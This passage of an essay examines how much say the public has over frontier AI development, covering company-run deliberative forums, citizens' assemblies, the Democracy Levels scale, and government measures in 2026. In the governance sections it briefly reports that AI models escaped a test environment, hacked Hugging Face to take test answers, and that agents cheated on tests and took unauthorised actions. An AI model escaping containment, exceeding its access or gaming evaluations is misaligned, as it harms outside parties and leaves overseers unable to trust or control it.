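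Stanford's lab then organised a larger collaboration, the Industry-Wide Forum, with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part online. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants were happy to give agents repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the user had to approve the final step.

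The companies welcomed these findings, unsurprisingly, since a company can add an approval button without giving up a product. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, quotes Cohere's chief AI officer as saying that the results underlined the importance of what the company was already focusing on. Meta's vice president for AI policy praised the collaboration. Neither named any change their company would make. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

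The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a series of consultations with people around the world. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, it announced a round linked to the Stanford forum, about how much freedom agents should have when they act for users. The organisers say in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that AI companies alone shouldn't decide how agents develop. But asking how much freedom to give agents assumes that somebody will build them.

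### Assemblies without a company in charge

The members of the Swiss assembly chose their own issues, so they could have discussed whether anyone should build superintelligence. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members' 20 proposals included a federal AI office, help for people whose jobs change, and labels for work made by humans. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". They wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions by itself and to leave everyone free not to use it.

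This is some evidence that ordinary people who set their own agenda will ask for control of AI before they ask for a halt. But it comes from one small assembly, hosted by a university centre for AI, and one of the assembly's proposals was long-term funding for research. Switzerland also has little power over the companies closest to superintelligence, so members may have concentrated on what their own government could do.

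New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a more local deliberation in Snohomish County, Washington. Over three weekends, 40 randomly selected residents discussed how the county government should use AI, and they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Each spent about 25 hours on the work, roughly a quarter of the time that members of the Cambridge citizens' board each spent on recombinant DNA. A county can decide not to buy a chatbot, so residents' opposition could have changed what happened in county offices, but not elsewhere. Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* reports that California's government is running a larger online deliberation about AI and work.

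Most national citizens' assemblies on AI are still only proposals. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee asked for one in its first interim report. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the committee repeated the request in June 2026. In Britain, a report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly.

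A recent global assembly was about climate and food security rather than AI, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). In July 2026 a coalition of universities and campaign groups met in Geneva to launch a "Citizens' Track" on AI, which Connected by Data (2026) presents as a way to connect public deliberation to the Global Dialogue, the UN's talks on governing AI. Its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), calls for the infrastructure that deliberation across borders would need. In September the campaigners were still working out how to run local assemblies.

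### How much power the organisers gave away

Ovadya and colleagues call their scale the Democracy Levels. They modelled it on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, where control passes by stages from the driver to the machine. Here is how it might apply to a company that wants to train a superintelligence and asks an assembly to set the highest acceptable risk:

| Level | What the company does with the assembly's risk limit |
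|---|---|
| L0 | There is no assembly, and the company sets its own limit |
| L1 | It considers the limit and may ignore it |
| L2 | It follows the limit unless it overrides it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | It must follow the limit |
| L4 | It must also call an assembly whenever a planned model meets a condition agreed in advance |
| L5 | It no longer controls when or how assemblies take place |

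Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at L1, and say that Anthropic's exercise arguably moved from L0 to L1. By the same definitions, none of the other trials gets any higher:

| Trial | Main question | Level | Could participants answer "do not build it"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | How should AI models behave? | L1 | No, unless a team added the question |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | What principles should a model follow? | L1 | No |
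| Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | How should chatbots and agents treat users? | L1 | No |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | How should people use agents? | L1 | No, but they could oppose particular uses |
| Global Dialogues round on agents | How much freedom should agents have? | L1 | No |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | Members chose | L1 at most | Yes, but to nobody with the power to stop it |
| Snohomish County | How should the county use AI? | L1 | Only to the county's own use |

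Some of these methods could not have used the answer "don't build it" even if participants had wanted to give it. Suppose 70% of the Americans who worked on Anthropic's constitution had agreed that the company should stop building more powerful models. Anthropic couldn't have trained Claude to follow that principle, because it is an instruction to the company's executives.

The levels measure how much power people have over a question, not how important the question is. A company could let the public decide how politely its chatbot speaks (L3) and still decide alone whether to build superintelligence. Meta does something similar with its Oversight Board, a panel that reviews what the company removes from its platforms. Ovadya and colleagues put the board at L4 for individual posts, where its rulings bind Meta, but at L1 for broader policy, where it only advises. They add that Meta didn't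 design the board to represent the public. Still, the board is good evidence that a technology company can bind itself to an outside decision when it wants to.

### Advice now, power later

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, compares OpenAI's programme to "market research masquerading as a public good". It objects that participants could only advise, and that OpenAI assumed from the start that AI was here to stay. It also criticises the list of principles from Anthropic's exercise, which included "AI should be more convenient". Such a vague principle suggests that participants didn't know what the principles were for, which the institute blames on the organisers.

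Abiri (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Public Constitutional AI*, that a company writing its own constitution is asking the public to trust it with political choices, however sensible its principles are. He would have citizens write a constitution through hearings and assemblies, and require companies to use it in training every frontier model in the country. This would give the public much more power than any of the trials did. But it would mainly control how models behave, so companies could still build a superintelligence that most citizens didn't want.

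The organisers reply that they are developing methods that could later carry real authority. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its experiments were not binding "at least for now", and that decisions to deploy the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight. Ovadya and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, warn that it can be risky to give binding power to a process that isn't ready for it. For example, if an online assembly could be flooded with fake accounts, a binding vote would be worse than an advisory one. Two of the teams that OpenAI funded also found that people who had deliberated were more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

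This reply was good in 2023, when hardly anyone had tried public deliberation about AI. It is less convincing three years later, because the methods have improved but companies have not given the public more power. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) partly concedes this. Siu helps run Stanford's forums and strongly supports them, but she says voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to encourage companies to use deliberation. A company that took the reply seriously could start with a small commitment, such as promising before an assembly meets to adopt its result unless specified conditions apply. Ovadya and colleagues say such a rule could have raised Anthropic's exercise to L2.

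Companies can also defend their narrow questions. People know how they want a chatbot to respond to them, and a company can act on the answer within weeks. If it asked whether to build superintelligence and the public said no, it might stop, and a rival might go ahead anyway. But Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing a decision is strongest when it affects outsiders, they can't easily opt out, and the effects are large. All three conditions apply much more clearly to superintelligence than to how a chatbot responds. Their examples of suitable decisions include what safety standards a more capable model must meet before release.

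*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests a workable role for lay people. An assembly could set limits in advance that officials would have to stay within if they later had to act quickly. It could also review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. For a superintelligence, the review might come too late, but members could set limits before training began. They might decide, for example, that no company may train a system that could escape human control until independent experts agree that it can be contained. None of the company trials gave participants a way to delay building a system.

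### A global consultation through the companies' own models

In her August 2026 essay in the magazine Noema, Landemore argues that there may not be time for a proper global assembly before AI becomes much more powerful. She thinks only the AI companies can reach enough people quickly, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users. She therefore wants the companies to use their best models to ask people what, if anything, they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it.

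The consultation would have three tiers:

1. Within months, AI models would interview people around the world and draft a short statement that most could accept.
2. People would then discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Over several years, countries would hold assemblies, and referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the earlier text.

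The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which has gained influence over decades. She also wants joint safety research and favourable deals on chips to be closed to countries and companies that refuse to take part.

The plan has a conflict of interest because a company hoping to build superintelligence would help run the interviews, and its model would summarise what people thought of the idea. This could affect the results even if the company didn't cheat. Suppose 30% of people say that nobody should build superintelligence, while 90% say that AI should help doctors. A model used to find statements that most people accept would include the point about doctors and leave out the objection.

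Landemore acknowledges much of this problem. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often had more extreme values than the average person. She suggests using several companies' models together, so that there is a record of where they disagree, and reporting regional differences instead of one global average. Using several models would help with a bias found in only one company's model, but would help less with a bias that all the companies shared, such as an interest in being allowed to continue building AI. It would be safer for the companies to supply only the connection to their users, and for an independent body to write the questions, keep the original answers and publish the analysis.

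People who don't use these products are a further difficulty. Suppose a quarter of adults use them, and 60% of users favour building superintelligence, compared with 35% of everyone else. The consultation would report 60% support, but the true figure would be:

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 41%

Landemore accepts that an unrepresentative consultation would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the constitutions away. This is a reasonable defence of a first draft about what AI is for, but a poor defence of any decision to go ahead with superintelligence, because there might be nobody left to correct that decision.

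Seven weeks later, Landemore and Audrey Tang published a proposal for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and help set the pace of AI development, independently of AI companies and national governments. Their argument relies on Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They compare catching the stag to a shared slowdown, and leaving for the hare to racing ahead alone.

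Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 4, and slowing down while a rival races at zero. It should slow down if the chance that all its rivals will do the same is above 40%. With five rivals, each independently 80% likely to keep its word, the chance is only:

0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33%

The company would race, although it would prefer that everyone slowed down. If it could be 90% sure that each rival would slow down, the chance that all of them would do so would rise to 59%, and the company would slow down too. Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need verification and a witness that all sides trust. They doubt that inspectors hired by the companies could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

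An assembly might be more credible than those inspectors, because its members would own no shares in AI companies and wouldn't answer to any government. But trust solves the problem only if the companies and governments prefer a shared slowdown. A government that cares more about leading than about safety will keep racing even if it trusts everyone else to stop. The members would also need someone to tell them whether the companies were keeping their promises, since they couldn't inspect data centres themselves.

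## Current practice: who decides, and what say the public has

In the United States, a company doesn't need anyone's permission to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The company's executives decide, usually under a safety policy that the company wrote itself. OpenAI has promised in its policy to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and taken the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the critical level. OpenAI, which judges for itself whether it has reached that level, did not confirm this.

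OpenAI responded by deactivating the research model involved and pausing parts of its frontier development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no company had solved safety well enough to keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, only days earlier. OpenAI chose what to pause, and nobody outside the company could make it pause more.

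The federal government has more control over releases. In mid-2026 its export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they thought it had similar capabilities. Officials can therefore block a release, at least for a while, but Nolan describes them as acting with few rules and little transparency, which makes it hard for voters to judge whether they are doing it well. Blocking a release also comes late, since a company can already have trained a dangerous model and used it internally.

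### What an outsider can do

An American who dislikes this arrangement can vote against the politicians who allow it. President Trump has promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that Amodei has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If Amodei is right, the most important decisions could be made before the next presidential election, in November 2028.

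Congress could act sooner, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and Trump as opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had helped make the House's earlier proposals obsolete. That is an awkward excuse, because progress will presumably make its next proposals obsolete too if Congress takes as long over them.

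Voters also compete with donors for politicians' attention. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This doesn't prove that the money changed any policy, but few opponents of superintelligence could give as much.

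Courts are more useful for harms that have already happened. After the Hugging Face hack, lawyers brought a class action against OpenAI in California, alleging that it had broken a state law on computer access. They argue that OpenAI can't escape liability by saying that its models acted autonomously. This case avoids the main problem with Wagner's collider lawsuit, because the break-in has happened and a California court has jurisdiction over OpenAI. Anthropic has warned potential investors that it too may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The prospect of paying damages may make companies more careful about hacking, but it wouldn't deter them from risking human extinction, because no company expects to pay damages after that.

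Residents can often do more about a data centre than about the models trained there. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit, so a local council can block one by refusing the permit. The refusal may not last, however. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre. The developer sued, the township settled, and the site became part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres.

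A refusal that does last may only move the project. Suppose a company needs one site and 20 towns could host it, each with an independent 70% chance of refusing. The chance that they all refuse is:

0.7<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.08%

Still, opposition in many towns at once can win concessions. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump said AI executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. He added that if the opposition continued, data centres would have to go overseas or elsewhere. Nozick recommended this kind of bargaining over a price, but only the neighbours take part in it. A new school in Michigan may be fair payment to them for noise and higher electricity bills, but it does nothing for a Kenyan who faces the same risk of extinction.

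Customers have less influence than you might expect from the companies' large user numbers. In late 2025 about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from roughly 300,000 businesses, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. One person cancelling a subscription hardly affects the company. A large bank that refused to renew its contract without an outside safety test might well get one. But the bank mainly needs to know whether the current model will leak its data, and has no particular reason to ask whether Anthropic should build superintelligence.

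Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Shareholders can usually vote on some company matters, but their votes are proportional to the shares they own, not to how much a decision affects them, which is the kind of stake Brighouse and Fleurbaey had in mind. A billionaire with little time left to live could outvote a thousand healthy children, even though each child has more years of life to lose.

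Protest takes only time and effort, but companies can easily ignore it. In September 2025 an activist named Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company stop. He fasted for 30 days, and the company did not stop. Protests against data centres have a better chance because a council can grant what the protesters want, and its members need the protesters' votes.

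AI companies' employees seem to have had more effect. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and the total later passed 1,300. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, partly in response to such concerns, although both were reportedly still working on more powerful models. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The incidents would probably have forced some response anyway, so it's hard to tell how much the employees added. Managers can also ignore employees' concerns. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face hack, to no effect.

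Employees are also a poor substitute for the public. They know far more about the danger than most people, but they have chosen to work on the technology, and many will become rich if it succeeds.

### What the companies say about their mandate

In a CBS 60 Minutes interview broadcast in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Fortune (2025) reports that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions and gave this as one reason for regulating AI.

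Amodei admitted that nobody elected him, but nobody elects the head of a drug company either. The public usually has an indirect say instead. A drug company, for example, can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and the regulator answers to an elected government. Amodei had no such approval, and CBS News pointed out that Congress had not passed any law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety.

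He made a similar point in September 2026, when he told CBS that it had always been "very strange" for a private company to be building this technology, and that the government and the public should have a stake in it (Rupar, 2026). Asked whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He was more open to oversight or "joint governance" by a group of democratically elected governments, but thought this would be "the work of years".

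Lovely compares this answer with Amodei's own forecasts. If joint governance takes years and extremely powerful AI could arrive next year, governments will start governing it after the companies have built it. Amodei's best reply is that he also wants to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him saying that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. He wants that time mainly for safety research, but governments could use it too. It might be enough to set up an inspectorate, though probably not a new international institution with real power over the companies.

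*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published in November, proposes a law that would require outside testing and let the US government block risky training. This would be a large change because officials, rather than executives, would hold the veto, and they could use it before a model exists. The public would not vote directly on these decisions. Americans could influence the officials by electing the politicians who oversee them, but people in other countries would have to rely on American officials to consider their interests.

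On 25 November Amodei denied a suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that neither efficiency nor security is a good enough reason for a society to give up legitimacy or the right to govern itself. This principle is demanding for him because one of his main arguments against a halt is about security, namely that authoritarian states might then build transformative AI first. If voters in the democracies heard that argument and still chose to stop, his principle would require Anthropic to stop, though he could consistently argue against a halt during the campaign.

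Jason Wolfe of OpenAI says the company also wants democratic processes, rather than individual companies, to determine the pace of AI progress. He adds that the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions without the necessary information, so he wants companies to disclose more about how they train models and use them internally. When Altman talks about giving people power, he sometimes seems to mean giving users more freedom to decide what to do with a model. In the interview that Austin criticises, he defended looser restrictions on AI partly because he wants people to have "the agency". Looser restrictions don't give non-users a say in whether OpenAI should build the model.

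Lovely's main complaint is that companies invite the public to adjust the technology but never to reject it. He points out that when Amodei wrote that society "must have a say", Amodei meant a say in how people use AI. Lovely thinks a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. He asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having some say over its use. Émile Torres makes much the same complaint about chatbots.

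The nuclear comparison is a good argument against private control but a weaker one for public control, because a government built the first nuclear weapon and told the public nothing until it had used one. Lovely also overstates his case when he says that people would never vote for this technology. About a third of Americans in one survey would allow superintelligence after proof that it was safe, and nobody knows how a real campaign would turn out. Lovely's argument doesn't depend on how people would vote, because a decision can belong to the public even if the public would make the same choice as the company.

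Others see nothing wrong with the present arrangement. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, returned to Amodei's admission a year after the interview and concluded that it was fine that nobody had elected him. Besides arguing that free countries don't hold votes on inventions, defenders can say that Americans elected a president who openly favours rapid AI development, and can punish his party if they dislike the results. That is a fair defence of Trump's right to set American policy. But most people who voted in 2024 were surely thinking about other things, so the election is weak evidence that they approved of superintelligence, and 96% of the world's people couldn't vote in it.

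### Demands for public agreement

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed by November, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Signatories are self-selected, so the count shows that many people care about the issue but does not measure the opinion of the public as a whole.

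At present, a company can go ahead unless somebody stops it. Under the Statement, it would have to wait until the public agreed. The public could collectively veto the project but couldn't approve it alone, because scientists would also have to be satisfied. A majority desperate for a cure therefore couldn't vote to accept a 20% risk. This would protect the minority who would refuse that risk, but it would also prevent seriously ill people from knowingly taking it.

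The signatories don't say how strong the buy-in must be or whose it must be. Suppose 70% of Americans favoured superintelligence and 40% of everyone else did. Since Americans are about 4% of the world's population, worldwide support would be:

0.04 × 70% + 0.96 × 40% ≈ 41%

The project would win an American referendum by a wide margin but lose a worldwide one. The Statement's vague wording probably helped it attract signatures from people who would disagree about which vote should count. Anyone turning the Statement into law would have to settle that question, and the company would have good reason to prefer the American vote.

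The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made a much smaller demand, asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, but did not call for anyone to use it yet. They wrote that society might need to "buy time", but didn't propose that the public should decide when. Their proposal would give people who aren't building AI no direct say, but it might make one possible, since a vote to slow down would achieve little if nobody could tell whether companies were obeying it.

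Some of the signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, were themselves involved in the decision. Companies have reason to want the government's help in slowing down because each fears that its rivals would overtake it if it slowed down alone. Geoff Penington of OpenAI also mentioned antitrust law, which could make it risky for competitors to agree on a slowdown among themselves.

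Most of their staff had not signed the letter when thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave an early count of about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI, and 2% at Google and its AI company DeepMind. Some of the others may have thought the letter too weak. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that wants to halt superintelligence, called it soft. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a statement about it by praising its potential to improve commutes.

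### What governments have done

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with Brockman for OpenAI. Each company agreed to four voluntary steps: strengthening its internal controls, trying to prevent its models from hacking other systems, working with an independent auditor, and setting up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee the companies.

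An outside auditor could catch problems that a company's own staff had missed or played down. But the auditor reports to the company's directors, and the steps don't require anyone to make the findings public. Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, and Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Nobody can sue a company for breaking a moral promise to the president, so the accord lacks the legal force of a constitution, which Trump compared it to and which people can enforce against a government in court. The accord does leave open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

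In Paris on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a broader declaration, often called the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies, but not Google or Meta. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training.

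Public evaluations would help people who can't question a company directly. A journalist in Nairobi could compare two companies' test results and ask why one had released a model that the other would have held back. But the companies could withhold anything that counts as sensitive, which may include the most alarming results. Outside evaluation is required only "where appropriate", and a company with a shutdown switch still decides when to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The declaration contains no penalties, no deadlines and no limit on how much risk a company may take.

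Al Jazeera reported on 23 November that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His proposal has the widest reach of the recent ones, since nearly every country belongs to the UN. It is also the least developed, and the UN can't force the United States or China to join.

States have passed binding laws on frontier AI safety, but Congress has not. In September the sponsors of three of these state laws said in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued through the New York State Assembly, that AI agents had been hacking companies and cheating on tests, which they called a "warning shot". California's law requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees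 who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. Companies don't need the state's approval before training a model.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful models in Europe to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and make them withdraw a model from the European market. This gives the Commission a veto over sales in Europe, but it wouldn't prevent an American company from training the same model in Texas and using it there.

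The table compares what these measures and proposals offer to people with no part in the decision:

| Measure or proposal | Status | What non-participants get | What people in countries without AI companies get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal control of releases | In force | A veto held by officials, whom only Americans can influence by voting | No say, and perhaps no access to the model |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No direct say | No direct say |
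| Paris Call | Voluntary | Information | The same information, and a voice if their government signs |
| California's law | Binding | Information, and a vote for Californians on who writes the law | Whatever information the companies publish |
| EU AI Act | Binding | A veto over sales in Europe, held by officials | No say, unless they live in the EU |
| Amodei's proposed law | Proposed | A veto over training, held by US officials | No direct say |
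| Guterres's framework | Proposed | A voice through their governments | The same |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Proposed | A collective veto | A share in the veto, if "public" means everyone |

No measure in force gives ordinary people a direct vote or veto over whether a company may train a superintelligence. Americans come closest, because they elect the government that could stop the leading companies.

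### Countries without leading AI companies

According to The Straits Times, developing countries have used the UN to demand a bigger say in the future of AI, and Singapore has proposed a UN convention on AI safety. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call alongside Britain, France and Japan, which gives it a voice in discussions about how to evaluate models but no power over AI companies in San Francisco. Kenya didn't sign, so its citizens have no representative in those discussions, though they can read what the companies publish.

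The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, prefer to deal with each other. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which would benefit everyone, but nobody else is included in it. Trump said he hadn't wanted to do even this much, because the United States was ahead.

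Amodei's joint governance might include more countries, but he spoke only of democratically elected governments. That would leave out more than a billion Chinese citizens, who have as much to lose as anyone. He reasonably fears giving authoritarian rulers control over superintelligence, and those rulers might not represent their citizens' wishes anyway. A global citizens' assembly like the one Landemore and Tang propose could include Chinese citizens without giving their government a seat, if the government let them attend and speak freely.

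The governments that signed in Paris also recognised a need for clearer legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. If they act on this, a Kenyan hospital that lost its records to an American company's escaped model might be able to claim compensation, but it would still have had no say in whether the company trained the model.
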